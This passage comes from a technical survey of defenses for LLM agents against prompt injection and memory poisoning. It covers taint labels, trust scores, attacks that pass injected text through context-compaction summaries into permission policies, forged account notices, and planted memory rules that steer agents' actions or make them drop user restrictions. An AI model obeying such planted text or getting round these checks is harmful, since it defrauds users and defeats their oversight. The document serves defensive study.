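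Some of the drawbacks of binary taint come from planners that ignore the labels. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) describes PRUDENTIA, an agent built on FIDES. PRUDENTIA uses the same two integrity labels as FIDES, but gives its planner the label of the planner's context and the policy for each tool. Before opening a hidden variable, the planner must explain why it needs to and list the calls it will make next.

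PRUDENTIA can also ask the user to endorse a piece of text. If an email contains a to-do list with ten items, one endorsement lets the agent carry out all ten. If the agent reads the email without an endorsement, it has to ask for approval ten times. The user has to examine the email carefully before endorsing it, because the endorsement covers anything an attacker added to the list.

Kolluri and colleagues argue that a fair comparison should count approvals, since many real agents ask before every consequential action. With o3-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2025, such an agent completed 24.3% of AgentDojo tasks without needing any approval. Adding labels raised this to 35.5%, and the figures for FIDES and PRUDENTIA were 50.1% and 59.1%. With o4-mini and unlimited approvals, PRUDENTIA needed 19.2 approvals over the successful tasks and FIDES 36.8, though PRUDENTIA completed slightly fewer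 tasks (73.2% against 75.7%).

Kolluri and colleagues also tested PRUDENTIA on WASP, a benchmark in which an agent browses simulated versions of GitLab and Reddit. No attack succeeded, and the agent needed no approvals. Attacks diverted the basic agent in 14.6% to 61.1% of cases, depending on the model and the site. But the user's tasks on WASP are easy for a labelled system, because an agent can post a comment or upvote a post without reading any untrusted text. They left FIDES out of the table because they expected it to perform about as well. PRUDENTIA improved on FIDES on AgentDojo through better planning and endorsement, without using trust scores.

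### Five levels of flow through a model

A label could also record how much of an input survives in the output. In *Reachability Across the NL/PL Boundary*, Xu, Cheng and colleagues (2026) distinguish five levels of survival in a system called PRISM.

| Level | What survives in the output | Example |
|---|---|---|
| L4 | Exact wording | A phrase from the question appears in the answer |
| L3 | Meaning in other words | "Fix the login bug" becomes "Resolve the authentication issue" |
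| L2 | A shorter version | A 500-word document becomes two sentences |
| L1 | A signal | A product review becomes a rating of 4 |
| L0 | Nothing | The model ignores the input or refuses to use it |

They divide the levels further, partly by the form of the output, to get 25 labels. Three language models labelled 8,119 pairs of inputs and outputs from real programs. In 7.0% of pairs, all the labels indicated that nothing had got through to the output.

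For taint tracking, PRISM reduces the 25 labels to a yes or no. An input counts as having no influence only if all its labels belong to a set of four, such as "ignored" and "policy refusal". The researchers tested this on 353 pairs of an input and a dangerous operation, such as running code or querying a database. Treating every input as influential caught all the real flows, but only 31.2% of the warnings were correct. With GPT-5.5 analyzing the surrounding code, PRISM raised that share to 72.5% and caught 93.6% of real flows. With other models, it caught between 88.2% and 90.0% of them.

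The gain in precision therefore came with missed flows. Most of the misses came from the analysis of the surrounding code, but some came from the labels. Of the inputs labeled "ignored", 13.3% could still reach the dangerous operation, although some of these also had other labels that kept the taint. The researchers did not test programs in which one model's output becomes another's input, where misses could accumulate.

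The level also predicts danger poorly. Inputs that the model turned into program code reached a dangerous operation in 85.2% of pairs, compared with 20.0% for yes-or-no decisions, 11.1% for paraphrases and none of 11 for general summaries. The program's use of the output mattered more than how much of the input survived. These tests did not count false statements that mislead a reader.

### Counting endorsements

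PerMIT uses a grade with a clearer meaning, the number of users or agents that have confirmed a piece of text. When an agent tries to use an untrusted memory in a sensitive tool, a confirmation screen shows the exact text, its source and the user's original instruction. In a shared memory, each identity can endorse an entry at most once. After ten endorsements for a particular tool, the entry becomes "community confirmed", and later users can use it without checking it again.

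If someone rejects an entry, PerMIT stops its promotion and asks the next 31 eligible users who need it to vote. Twenty votes in favor let the entry continue toward promotion, and twelve against remove it. Let q be the chance that an honest reviewer catches a poisoned entry, and suppose the attacker controls two identities, one of which can vote on the panel. The chance of promotion in one attempt is then at most

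(1 − q)⁸ + Pr[at least 19 of 30 honest panelists accept].

With q = 0.6, the first term is about 0.07% and the second about 0.83%, for a total of 0.896%. Raising the required number of endorsements reduces only the first term. Lowering q or giving the attacker more identities raises the limit, and an attacker with ten identities could promote an entry alone.

The limit assumes that each honest reviewer still has at least a 60% chance of catching the poison after others have missed it. If they all used the same model and shared its blind spots, the chance of promotion could approach 40%. Repeated attempts also raise the risk: if each has a 0.896% chance of success, the chance that at least one of 100 independent attempts succeeds is about 59%.

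In a simulated community of 120 users, reusing endorsements cut required approvals by an average of 2.36 per user, or 38%. In tests with real models, groups of up to 90 agents built shared knowledge bases, and none of 12 injected entries became community confirmed. These endorsements suit general knowledge that many people need, but they would not help with the supplier's thread, because only one company has a reason to read it.

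### What binary labels make easier

Binary labels are easier to audit than graded scores. The two-label baseline in the *PerMIT* paper let four attacks through with the model GLM-5, and the researchers traced them to a programming error. An email search marked the session untrusted in one record, but the check on outgoing messages used a different one. The logs showed an untrusted read followed by a check that treated the session as trusted. A graded score of 0.83 that should have been 0.79 leaves no such contradiction in the log.

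Garby and colleagues raise a related objection to the FIDES rule that can let short answers past a policy. An auditor cannot tell whether the rule admitted a harmless value or a real leak on a particular run. An explicit endorsement command at least marks where in the program someone decided to trust the data.

Labels also combine consistently when agents pass summaries to one another, because joins give the same result in any order and grouping, and repeating a document does not change them. Minimums of trust scores share these properties, but averages depend on grouping. If one agent summarizes two documents that score 0.9 and another combines that summary with a third document that scores 0.1, averaging in two steps gives 0.5, while averaging all three at once gives 0.63. An attacker could benefit from a change in how the system groups documents.

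A score with a threshold also lets an attacker search for content that passes it. Devarangadi Sunil, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents*, scored the stored memories of a health-records agent and found that a badly chosen threshold either blocked every entry or missed subtle attacks. Even a well-chosen threshold may fail against an attacker who adapts. Kolluri and colleagues cite research in which such attackers bypassed more than a dozen defenses that rely on a model's judgment. *CAPTURE* (2026), a system that infers whether a change to an agent's memory is genuine, had no reliable advantage over simply filtering by source when attackers adapted to it.

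Under binary taint, no wording helps the attacker as long as the source is labeled correctly. *Forget to Improve* (2026) illustrates the difference with a memory that ranks entries by usefulness. Injections succeeded about 80% of the time when the ranking ignored where an entry came from and never succeeded once it included a term for origin, although forging the origin weakened the protection.

In May 2026, *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* found trust labels in eight academic designs but in none of the production systems it surveyed.

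### Flowsh

Flowsh, which Kim, Trampert and colleagues (2026), in *FLOWSH*, describe, applies labels to an agent's command line. This is a hard setting because one short command can start programs that open many files and contact several servers. Flowsh watches which files and servers a command uses and joins all their labels:

ℓ(command) = ℓ(conversation) ⊔ ℓ(arguments) ⊔ ℓ(files) ⊔ ℓ(servers).

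It keeps file changes in a separate layer until a policy check has passed, and checks network requests before sending them. Every file the command writes keeps the command's label, so the label is still attached when a later session reads the file.

Kim and colleagues tested Flowsh with GPT-6.2 Sol on 17 office tasks and on Terminal-Bench, a set of 89 command-line tasks. In the tests with approvals, Flowsh asked for permission whenever it could not guarantee safety. The lax sandbox in the table allows every operation.

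| Measure | Lax sandbox | Flowsh |
|---|---|---|
| Office tasks completed, with approvals | 96.1% | 88.2% |
| Approvals per completed office task | 6.7 | 1.2 |
| Terminal-Bench tasks completed, with approvals | 77.5% | 67.8% |
| Approvals per completed Terminal-Bench task | 9.7 | 0.4 |
| Office tasks completed, no approvals | 94.1% | 58.8% |
| Terminal-Bench tasks completed, no approvals | 77.9% | 61.8% |
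| Attacks that succeeded, no approvals | 100% | 0% |

In the attack tests, the attacker got full control of the model's output as soon as the planted text reached its input. The 0% therefore does not depend on how well GPT-6.2 Sol resists injections.

Without approvals, Flowsh completed all 18 office runs that used only trusted data and all six that used untrusted but public data. It completed only six of the 27 that combined untrusted and private data. Paying a supplier belongs to this last group because it requires both the supplier's emails and the company's own records.

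Flowsh also marks too much as untrusted. Opening a file counts as reading all of it, and a file that a command reads last affects the labels of files the command wrote earlier. Each server has a single label, so everything on GitHub is equally trusted or untrusted.

The approval figures are based on an ideal reviewer who always recognizes an attack. Real users approve about 93% of permission requests in the coding agent Claude Code, according to Anthropic figures that Kim and colleagues cite. Flowsh may make the reviewer's job easier, because in 39 of 45 attack runs its first request was about the attack itself. Kim and colleagues have not tested whether people make better decisions as a result.

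### Labels for permission, scores for review

A system can use both if scores can only add restrictions. The agent may then act only when

the labels permit the action and the score is high enough.

An attacker who completely defeats the trust score can still trigger only the actions that the labels permit. A policy that allowed an action when either the score or the labels permitted it would lose this protection.

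Scores can also decide what a person looks at first. Suppose the company receives 200 invoice threads a week and an accountant has time to read 20 closely. The labels block every payment to a new account, and every payment above a fixed amount, until the accountant approves it. Reputation and detector scores rank the waiting threads, and a flow estimate highlights the sentences that most influenced each summary. If payments the accountant has not reached stay blocked, a wrong score cannot release money, though it can delay a legitimate payment or draw attention to the wrong sentence. An attacker could still send many suspicious-looking emails to waste the accountant's time, or earn a good score in the hope of a less careful review.

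Wen attaches a confidence between 0 and 1 to each taint label. This number could help sort warnings in the same way. If the system instead drops labels with low confidence, the attacker can again search for the threshold.

Singh's defense for agent memory limits a score by its source:

trust = min(provenance, content).

If unknown senders have a limit of 0.2, the confident false statement that scored 0.96 gets 0.2. In Singh's tests, no attacks succeeded under this rule when the attacker flooded the memory with false statements, while simple baselines failed every time. The rule needs taint tracking, which Singh describes but did not implement. Without it, a summary by the company's own quarantined model would count as coming from the company, and the attacker's statement would get the company's limit instead of the sender's.

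## What survives when deployed agents compact their context

Labels and trust scores both need software that tracks where each piece of text came from. Many deployed agents lose this information during ordinary work. A language model can read only a limited amount of text at once, so when a conversation nears that limit, the software running the agent has a model summarize the earlier turns and continues from the summary. Developers call this context compaction. The summary draws on everything the agent has read, including any text an attacker wrote.

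### A summary where the user's words stand

*LLM Agent Authorization Across Context Compaction* (Fei, Fei and colleagues, 2026) studies how compaction affects defenses that derive an agent's permissions from the user's request. One such defense is Progent. Its policy generator, a model, reads the latest user message and the tool descriptions, then writes a list of permitted tools with limits on their arguments. Ordinary software checks each tool call against this policy. The generator's context is clean because it has read no emails or web pages when it writes the policy.

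Compaction undermines this because Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex insert the summary as a user message, so the policy generator reads a summary of a tainted context as if the user had written it. Fei and colleagues recorded 1,108 automatic compactions, 100 in Claude Code and 1,008 in Codex, and the summary became the latest user message every time. Eight other agent tools, including Gemini CLI and OpenHands, also insert the summary as a user message, according to their code.

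In one example, a user asks a banking agent how much they spent in March. The agent reads a transaction containing an instruction to pay the attacker, and Progent blocks the transfer because answering the question doesn't require one. When the session compacts, the summary lists the blocked transfer as unfinished work. The policy generator reads the summary and writes a new policy that permits exactly one transfer, to the attacker's account, and the software enforces that policy correctly.

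This failure can occur only in a system that writes a new policy for each request. Progent's own integrations write one policy per session, and no later summary can change it. However, in two-task sessions without attacks, the agent completed the second task in only 7 of 60 sessions with a fixed policy, compared with 41 of 60 when each request got its own policy.

The researchers varied the policy generator's inputs after attacked banking tasks from AgentDojo to see what changes the policy. GPT-4o mini acted as the agent and wrote the summaries, and GPT-4o wrote the policies. The user's next message only asked the agent to continue.

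| What the policy generator read | Policies with new permissions | Policies that included the attacker's account |
|---|---|---|
| The next message only | 0 of 30 | 0 of 30 |
| The user's request, restated | 5 of 30 | 0 of 30 |
| The summary without the injected text | 9 of 16 | 0 of 16 |
| The full summary, as a user message | 21 of 30 | 16 of 30 |
| The next message, with the summary as a tool result | 0 of 28 | 0 of 28 |

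Progent does not read tool results when it first writes a policy, so the same summary had no effect as a tool result. When the summary was a user message, Progent often added permissions even if the injected text had been removed, but it added the attacker's account only when given the full summary. In a larger comparison, attacks succeeded after compaction in 31 of 100 cases with Progent and 33 of 100 with no defense.

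### Retention and its bound

An attacker's identifier (an account number, email address or web address) can reach the policy only if the summary keeps it. Retention is the share of summaries that do. Fei and colleagues collected 1,472 summaries of AgentDojo runs, written with both their own prompts and prompts shipped in products. Of these, 918 dropped the identifier, and none of the 918 resulting policies included it.

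This has a short proof. Let x be the attacker's identifier, and suppose the generator reads only a summary and the tool descriptions, then writes a policy of at most ℓ characters. Let h be the min-entropy of x given what the generator read, so no value of x has probability above 2^−h. The proof also assumes that the attacker chose x independently of the generator and the tool descriptions.

Once the generator has written its policy, the policy is a fixed string. A substring is determined by where it starts and ends, so there are at most ℓ² different substrings. Each equals x with probability at most 2^−h, and adding these probabilities gives

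Pr[the policy includes x] ≤ ℓ² · 2^−h.

A random ten-digit account number has a min-entropy of 33.2 bits. For a 2,000-character policy, the bound on the probability of a match is 2,000² / 10¹⁰ = 0.0004. This bound is quite loose because only ten-character substrings can match, and the policy has at most 1,991 of them. Counting only those substrings lowers the bound to about 0.0000002.

The bound is uninformative if the summary keeps the account number, because the generator can then copy x, so h is zero and the limit is ℓ², which is far above 1. Keeping part of the number also weakens the bound. If the summary keeps the last four digits, a million possibilities remain and the formula gives a limit of 4, although counting only ten-character substrings lowers the limit to 0.2%.

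The proof also doesn't cover identifiers that the generator can find elsewhere. In tests on Agent Security Bench, where the attacker registers a malicious tool, the tool's name was already in the list the generator read. The policy permitted that tool in 4 of 63 cases where the summary had dropped its name, and in 56 of 129 where the summary had kept it.

A policy can also permit the attacker's payment without including the account number. Progent checks only the arguments a rule mentions, so a rule that limits the amount but not the recipient allows a transfer to anyone. This happened in 78 of 410 banking policies written from summaries that had dropped the account number. An agent run under policies of this kind completed the attacker's action in 26 of 80 cases, each time after rereading the poisoned item. A prompt designed to suppress identifiers reduced retention to zero, but 41% of the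 banking policies still allowed the transfer.

Retention varied widely across 18 compaction prompts from 11 products. On banking tasks, it ranged from 8% with Cline's prompt to 85% with one of Claude Code's alternative prompts. Many of these prompts include instructions to keep exact names and numbers because an agent needs them to continue its work. A long conversation did not reliably remove the attacker's account. With Claude Code's default prompt, adding up to 64 harmless tool calls never lowered retention by more than one run in ten, and sometimes raised it.

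### What warnings in a summary achieve

A summary can keep an account number but warn that it came from an injection. Fei and colleagues checked summaries for words such as "suspicious", "untrusted" and "phishing". Among summaries that kept the attacker's identifier, the identifier appeared in the policy in 7 of the 230 cases where the summary contained such a word and 349 of the 536 where it did not.

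The warning words don't explain this whole difference, because summaries that contain them may also describe the account differently in other ways. To test the effect of a warning directly, the researchers added one warning sentence to each of 150 summaries and changed nothing else. The share of policies that included the identifier fell from 61% to 39%. Among summaries that described the account as part of a declined request but contained no warning word, 42% still led to a policy that included the identifier.

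Stronger models recognized injected instructions well. GPT-5.4 mini and GPT-5.5 added a warning to 219 of the 220 summaries that kept an identifier from an injected instruction. On banking tasks, one of their 79 resulting policies included the attacker's account, compared with 11 of 26 for GPT-4o mini.

They did much worse when the attacker's account number appeared as ordinary data. In one test, a user gives the agent their landlord's account number and asks what a notice says. The notice, written by the attacker, states a different account number but contains no instructions to the model. The session then compacts, and the user asks the agent to pay the rent. The table shows how often the resulting policy allowed payment to the attacker's account.

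| Model that wrote the policy | From the summary | From the user's own messages |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 290 of 320 (91%) | 0 of 80 |
| GPT-5.5 | 189 of 320 (59%) | 0 of 80 |

Both policy generators received the same summaries, written by GPT-5.4 mini and GPT-5.5. The summaries usually recorded the notice's account next to the user's, without a warning. When the notice contained an injected instruction instead, none of the 320 policies allowed the payment.

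GPT-5.4 mini, acting as the agent under policies written from the summaries, paid the attacker in 33 of 80 runs. In a small test of Claude Code, the policy allowed the rent to go to the attacker's account in 4 of 5 sessions. Claude Code doesn't include Progent, so the researchers generated those policies separately, using the summaries Claude Code had written.

### The text-only bound

An attacker can forge a landlord's notice of a new account number in the same form as a genuine one. Fei and colleagues prove a limit on how well any system can distinguish the two if the text is its only evidence of who wrote each part.

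Let t be all the text the system reads. Write P_L(t) for its probability when a legitimate source wrote the notice, and P_A(t) when the attacker did. Let g(t) be the probability that the system, having read t, allows a payment to the account in the notice. Since the system sees nothing except t, it uses the same g in both cases. If p_L and p_A are the overall chances that it allows the payment for a genuine and a forged notice, then

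p_L − p_A = Σₜ [P_L(t) − P_A(t)] · g(t).

Each g(t) lies between 0 and 1. The sum is therefore largest when g is 1 for every text that is likelier to come from the legitimate source and 0 for every other text. Its value is then the total variation distance between the two distributions,

TV(P_L, P_A) = ½ Σₜ |P_L(t) − P_A(t)|,

which is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they never produce the same text. It follows that

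p_L − p_A ≤ TV(P_L, P_A).

Some system always reaches this limit, but building it would require knowing both distributions, and the attacker chooses one of them.

Suppose the distance is 0.05. Then a system that accepts 95% of genuine notices must accept at least 90% of forged ones, and one that accepts only 1% of forged notices can accept at most 6% of genuine ones. The distance is zero if the attacker imitates both the format and the typical values of genuine notices, and nothing else in the text depends on who wrote them. The system then accepts both kinds equally often.

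Telling the compactor to remove suspicious content can't get around the limit, because the result still depends only on t. The same applies to a detector, a stronger policy generator or a second model that reviews the summary. Any of these may catch an attacker whose text differs from genuine notices, but a detector that blocks 90% of perfectly forged notices also blocks 90% of genuine ones.

The 91% rate is avoidable, because the theorem limits the difference between p_L and p_A, not p_A itself. A system can make both probabilities zero by accepting only accounts that the user has stated, but then a landlord who really has changed banks cannot be paid at the new account until the user confirms it. A system could also check a bank's confirmation or the company's supplier records. The theorem would not apply to that system, because it has evidence from outside the text.

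### Tests of detectors and trained models

*On Task, Off Track* (Gong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models with injections that requested answers close to the user's task. If a user wants a workshop announcement, for example, the injection might request the same announcement with the wrong starting time. On language tasks, these injections succeeded more often against every model than injections with fixed, unrelated targets, by 9.3 to 35.8 percentage points. For Meta-SecAlign-70B, a model trained to resist prompt injection, the success rate rose from 3.2% with unrelated targets to 36.7%. These attacks still used instructions, so they are only indirect evidence about forged records, but they show that a low success rate for obvious attacks can be misleading.

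In *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning*, Louck (2026) used a language model to rate how malicious stored text was, from 0 to 100, and varied the score at which the system blocked an action. The test covered 81 attack runs and 27 legitimate ones.

| Blocking threshold | Legitimate actions allowed | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0% |
| 5 | 33% | 4% |
| 20 | 85% | 19% |
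| 75 | 100% | 26% |
| 100 | 100% | 56% |

Louck concludes that no threshold separates malicious from legitimate items. At a threshold of 75, however, the two success rates differ by 74 percentage points, so the detector was imperfect but the attacks in this test were still quite distinguishable from the legitimate cases, unlike in the zero-distance case. An attacker who imitated legitimate records more closely could narrow the difference.

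### The witnessed-request gate

Fei and colleagues' remedy lets the agent keep reading the summary but gives the policy generator only the user's own messages, word for word. A component they call the witnessed-request gate makes sure nobody has altered these messages.

The gate uses message authentication codes, which are short tags that only someone with a secret key can compute. When a user message arrives, the software attaches a tag covering the message's text, source, session and position in the sequence. At compaction, a trusted program copies all the tagged messages unchanged and adds another tag covering the complete ordered list. Before the generator writes a policy, the gate checks every tag and confirms that the list contains as many messages as the session has received. If any check fails, the generator gets nothing and the agent gets an empty policy, which permits no tool calls.

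Each check prevents a different attack. Without the individual tags, an attacker could forge a user message in a session file that the agent can edit. Without the tag on the list, an attacker could replay an old payment request, since its own tag would still be valid. Without the count, an attacker could leave out the latest message, in which the user may have canceled the payment.

Fei and colleagues prove that the generator receives exactly the user's messages or nothing, unless the attacker can forge a tag. The proof assumes that the agent cannot access the keys and counters and that the software correctly identifies which messages came from the user. For any fixed set of user messages, the attacker can therefore cause only two different inputs to the generator at each compaction, which gives at most 1 bit of min-capacity. The attacker can use that bit to block the agent but not to rewrite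 its permissions. The retention bound applies here too, but to the user's messages instead of the summary.

The researchers tested the gate in 40 attacked AgentDojo runs. The last row of the table is the run without compaction.

| Policy generator reads | Agent reads | Policies that allow the attacker's call | Attacks completed | User tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summary | Summary as a user message | 24 | 7 | 9 |
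| Next message only | Summary as a tool result | 0 | 0 | 18 |
| User's messages, through the gate | Summary as a user message | 5 | 0 | 13 |
| User's messages, through the gate | Summary as a tool result | 6 | 0 | 19 |
| User's messages, through the gate | User's messages only | 2 | 1 | 26 |
| User's request | Full conversation | 8 | 2 | 27 |

Zero completed attacks in 40 runs is still consistent with a true rate of about 7%. Moving the summary into a tool result alone also stopped every attack here, and the agent completed nearly as many tasks. The rent test shows the advantage of the gate more clearly. When the generator read only the user's last message, which asked the agent to pay the rent, it did not restrict the recipient in any session. With the gate, it also had the account number the user had given earlier, and the resulting policies blocked all 34 of the agent's attempts to pay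 the attacker.

Fei and colleagues then tried eight attacks on the gate itself, including forged, replayed and missing messages, and ran each one on 76 conversations. In all 608 trials, the generator received either the correct messages or nothing. The checks took less than half a millisecond per request.

OpenAI has adopted a simpler form of this separation in Codex. Its automatic reviewer, Guardian, checks whether the user authorized an action, and since October 15, 2026, it has treated compaction summaries as the assistant's words. When the researchers altered a saved summary to list a payment to the attacker as the user's pending request, the earlier version of Guardian approved 5 of 33 such payments and the newer one approved none. The researchers also built a filter that accepts every user message except those marked as summaries. Within a single process, it worked as well as the gate,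 but it accepted messages replayed from files the agent could edit.

### What the gate leaves open

The gate protects only what the user has said. If the accountant tells the payment agent to pay the invoice in the supplier's thread, the account number is in the thread, not the request. The policy must then either leave the recipient unrestricted or block the payment. For such values, the text-only bound still applies until the company authenticates the source, for instance with signed records from its supplier database.

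Guardian had the same problem. Both versions approved 2 of 33 attacker payments when the user's message told the agent to follow a landlord's notice. An attacker who gets the user to paste a forged notice into a message also bypasses the gate.

An attacker can still affect the agent's choices within the policy because the agent reads the summary. For example, a summary that leaves out the warehouse's complaint could lead the agent to pay the right supplier too early. The gate would not stop that payment if the policy permits it.

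The tests used replayed AgentDojo sessions, and Fei and colleagues have not yet built the gate into a production agent. They describe another way text can be misattributed. When Claude Code delegates work to a second agent, that agent receives the first agent's instructions as a user message. To handle this, the gate would need to carry the original user's words into the new session.

### User instructions that compaction drops

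Compaction can also remove restrictions that the user or company set. In *Governance Decay*, Chen (2026) gave agents a rule, such as a ban on emailing people outside the company, and later asked them to break it. None of the seven models tested broke the rule while it was still in the conversation, but after compaction they broke it 30% of the time. Agents broke the rule in 0 of 90 runs where the summary kept it, and in 38% of 315 runs where the summary had dropped it or an attacker had removed it.

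This is suppression, the loss of correct information. It mainly affected rules that a model would have no reason to follow unless told to. The violation rate rose by 50 percentage points for company-specific policies, but by only 6 for general safety rules such as refusing to reveal private data. The model that wrote the summary mattered more than the one that acted on it. Agents that read a summary by GLM-5.1 broke company policies in 7% to 13% of runs, but GLM-5.1 broke them in 53% of runs when it read a summary by DeepSeek-V4-Flash.

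Shorter summaries lost more rules. When Chen cut the word limit from 300 to 15, the share of summaries that kept the rule fell from 88% to 23%. Attackers could also plant instructions for the compactor to leave out a rule. A fixed version of this attack never succeeded against one model, but an optimized version succeeded in 65% of runs.

Chen's remedy was to copy the rules word for word after each compaction, which took about 47 tokens. This brought violations back to zero in the main tests, though simple versions of the remedy failed in some harder ones. The witnessed-request gate would likewise preserve a rule that the user typed. But a rule in a company document or a memory file would not reach the policy generator unless the company had designated that source as trusted.

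Compaction can assemble an attack from harmless-looking parts. *Safe to Check, Unsafe to Use* (2026), by Liu, Zhang and She, presents an attack called Relink. According to Fei and colleagues, none of its planted fragments is malicious until compression joins them. A filter that checks each tool result separately before compaction could therefore miss the attack.

### Attacker text in long-term memory

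A compaction summary normally lasts for one session, but many agents also keep notes that they read in later sessions. An attacker's text can get into these notes and affect the agent weeks after the original email or web page is gone.

Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *What If Prompt Injection Never Left?*, measured each step of this process in 486 test cases with five models. The agent first encountered the attacker's text and could save it to memory, a file or an application. The researchers then ended the session, deleted the conversation and gave the agent a harmless task in a new one. On average, the agent stored the attacker's content in 77% of cases. Stored content entered the later session 86% of the time, and when it did, it changed the agent's behavior 65% of the time. Overall, 42% of attacks succeeded.

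False facts survived this process best, succeeding in 74% of cases, compared with 36% for attempts to change the agent's actions and 7% for planted preferences. This fits the finding that compactors warn about instructions more readily than about data. DeepSeek-V4-Pro stored almost everything and had the highest overall attack success rates, from 53% to 74% depending on the kind of task. The much smaller Llama 3.1 8B stored nearly as much but acted on it less often.

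Users may not notice these attacks. *MemHarmBench* (Wang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents follow rules they have stored from outside content. For example, an agent might read a note setting a rule for future expense reports, and later write a report that names the wrong recipient. When agents had stored a rule, they followed it in 59% to 76% of later tasks, depending on the agent and model. In an average of 56% of the cases with a stored rule, they followed the rule, completed the user's task and showed no unusual behavior. The test made storage more likely because the first task explicitly asked the agent to adopt a working convention.

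Stored text can also determine which tools an agent uses. In *From Storage to Steering*, Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) placed rules about tool choice in the memories of agents built on GPT-5 mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. In sessions with no earlier conversation, the agents chose the attacker's tool in 97% to 100% of tasks, but never chose it when their memories were clean or harmless. The effect persisted after more than 30 rounds of interaction.

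### Authority that follows a memory's origin

Louck describes how stored text can lose its link to an untrusted source. An agent may rewrite a web page as its own note, a trusted tool may return text supplied by an attacker, or an attacker may plant the same claim in several places so that the copies appear to confirm one another. Louck's design, TMA-NM, records the source of each item when the agent stores it and keeps that record outside the text. Notes and tool outputs based on untrusted content are also labeled untrusted, as in ordinary taint tracking.

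When the agent proposes a payment or another consequential action, the software checks where the important value, such as the payee's account, came from. If it came from untrusted memory, the action needs either confirmation from at least two independent trusted sources or the user's approval of that exact action. For a supplier's new account number, the two sources could be the company's own records and confirmation from the bank.

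Louck checked this rule with a program that explores every reachable state of a small model with three memory items, at most two sessions and a threshold of two trusted sources. Untrusted memory did not lead to a consequential action without the required confirmation in any of the 3,270 states. The program found an attack when the software based its decision on the text or on a record of derivation that rewording could erase. A further argument extends the safety result to any number of items and sessions, but part of it was done by hand.

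Tests with eight models compared TMA-NM with simplified versions of other defenses. The last column averages over the three ways of disguising a source.

| Defense | Direct attacks that succeeded | Disguised attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| None | 84% | 68% |
| Score based on the text | 0% | 68% |
| Record of derivation | 0% | 47% |
| Labels that last for one session | 84% | 68% |
| TMA-NM | 0% | 0% |

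The one-session labels, modeled on CaMeL and FIDES, did no better than no defense because Louck's version assumes that all stored memory is clean. This result shows the danger of discarding labels when an agent saves text, not a weakness in the labels themselves. TMA-NM's zero attack success rate also follows directly from its rule, since the test gave it correct information about every source. Attacks on TMA-NM still never succeeded after a wait of up to eight sessions, while attacks on the undefended agent continued to succeed 51% to 61% of the time.

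The design is only as reliable as its trusted sources. When Louck let an attacker control two independent sources, 67% of attacks succeeded, and requiring a third source brought this back to zero. Two sources that get their data from the same supplier may fail together, so the software has to know about such connections and count those sources as one.

TMA-NM also doesn't stop untrusted memory from influencing ordinary answers. It checks actions by their values, such as the payee, so it has the same gap as a CaMeL-style policy. For example, a false note in memory that the warehouse has withdrawn its complaint could still lead to a payment to the supplier's usual account.

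## Limiting how much one source can change a summary

Requiring two independent sources before a payment helps because an attacker may control only one of them. Designers can apply the same idea to summaries. Suppose the company summarizes ten documents about a delivery, including the supplier's emails, the carrier's records and the warehouse's notes. Designers would aim to limit how far any one document can shift the summary from what the model would have written without an attack.

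### The ratio bound

Let x be the documents without an attack, and x′ the same documents after an attacker has replaced one of them. A summarizer satisfies the ratio bound if

Pr[Y ∈ B | x′] ≤ e^ε · Pr[Y ∈ B | x]

for every such pair and every set B of summaries. The designer chooses ε, and at ε = 0 no single document has any influence. Computer scientists call this condition differential privacy and mostly use it to stop published results from revealing one person's data. Unlike the reference-distribution bound, which compares an attack with the attacker's own best results, it compares the attack with unattacked behavior.

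Suppose 1% of unattacked summaries would make the payment agent pay too early. With ε = 0.5, replacing one document multiplies that probability by at most e^0.5 ≈ 1.65, so it stays at or below about 1.6%. The bound applies once per replaced document, so replacing k documents multiplies the probability by at most e^(kε). For three documents, the factor is e^1.5 ≈ 4.48 and the limit is about 4.5%. For ten, the factor is about 148, which puts the limit above 100%, so the bound no longer restricts the probability.

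*Data Poisoning against Differentially-Private Learners* (Ma, Zhu and Hsu, 2019) proves the corresponding result for an attacker's expected gain. The attacker in the paper alters k examples in a model's training data, but the proof uses only the ratio condition, so the result also holds for any summarizer that satisfies that condition. The paper also shows that an attacker needs at least (ln r)/ε items to multiply the expected gain by a factor r. At ε = 0.5, for example, raising a 1% chance of success to 50% takes at least eight documents.

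For rare harms, a ratio bound is a much stronger guarantee than a small capacity limit. A ratio bound of ε = 0.5 implies that one document's min-capacity is at most 0.72 bits, but a capacity limit of 0.72 bits alone would still let an attacker raise the chance of early payment by 65 percentage points.

Many practical systems satisfy only a weaker version, which adds a small constant δ to the right-hand side. An outcome that never happens without an attack can then happen with probability δ. With δ = 0.1%, the limit for three documents rises from 4.5% to 5.0%.

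### Enforcing a limit while the model writes

An ordinary language model satisfies the ratio bound only with a very large ε, because a planted instruction can make an otherwise very unlikely sentence almost certain. *DP-Fusion* (Thareja, Nakov and colleagues, 2025) limits the influence at each token. The model computes its next-token probabilities from the trusted text alone, and again with one untrusted document added. Software then mixes the two distributions, giving the second as much weight as it can without exceeding a cap on the Rényi divergence, which measures how far the mixture is from the trusted-only distribution. With several untrusted documents, it makes one mixture for each and averages them.

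The method is mainly meant to protect private data, but Thareja and colleagues also tested it against prompt injection. Attacks using one poisoned document succeeded at least 90% of the time against undefended models and never succeeded at the three cap settings they report.

The proven limit is much weaker than that result suggests, because the allowances for separate tokens add up. In the privacy tests, which allowed up to 900 tokens, ε was between 16 and 66. Even an ε of 16 lets a probability grow by a factor of e^16, or about 9 million, so the limit would allow a 1% chance of harm to become a certainty. Part of ε comes from converting the Rényi limit into a ratio bound, which adds 6.9 when δ = 0.001, even if the document has no influence. Calculating the limit on harm directly from the divergence avoids that constant, but at these settings the result is also above 100%.

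With DP-Fusion, the protected text also contributed little. Perplexity (lower is better) was between 1.42 and 1.46, compared with 1.03 for the original text and 1.46 with the protected words deleted.

### Separate answers and a vote

Another approach processes each source alone and then combines the results. *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) introduced it for retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which software fetches documents and a model answers a question from them. In the paper's system, RobustRAG, the model reads each document in a separate context, so a malicious document can corrupt only the answer drawn from it.

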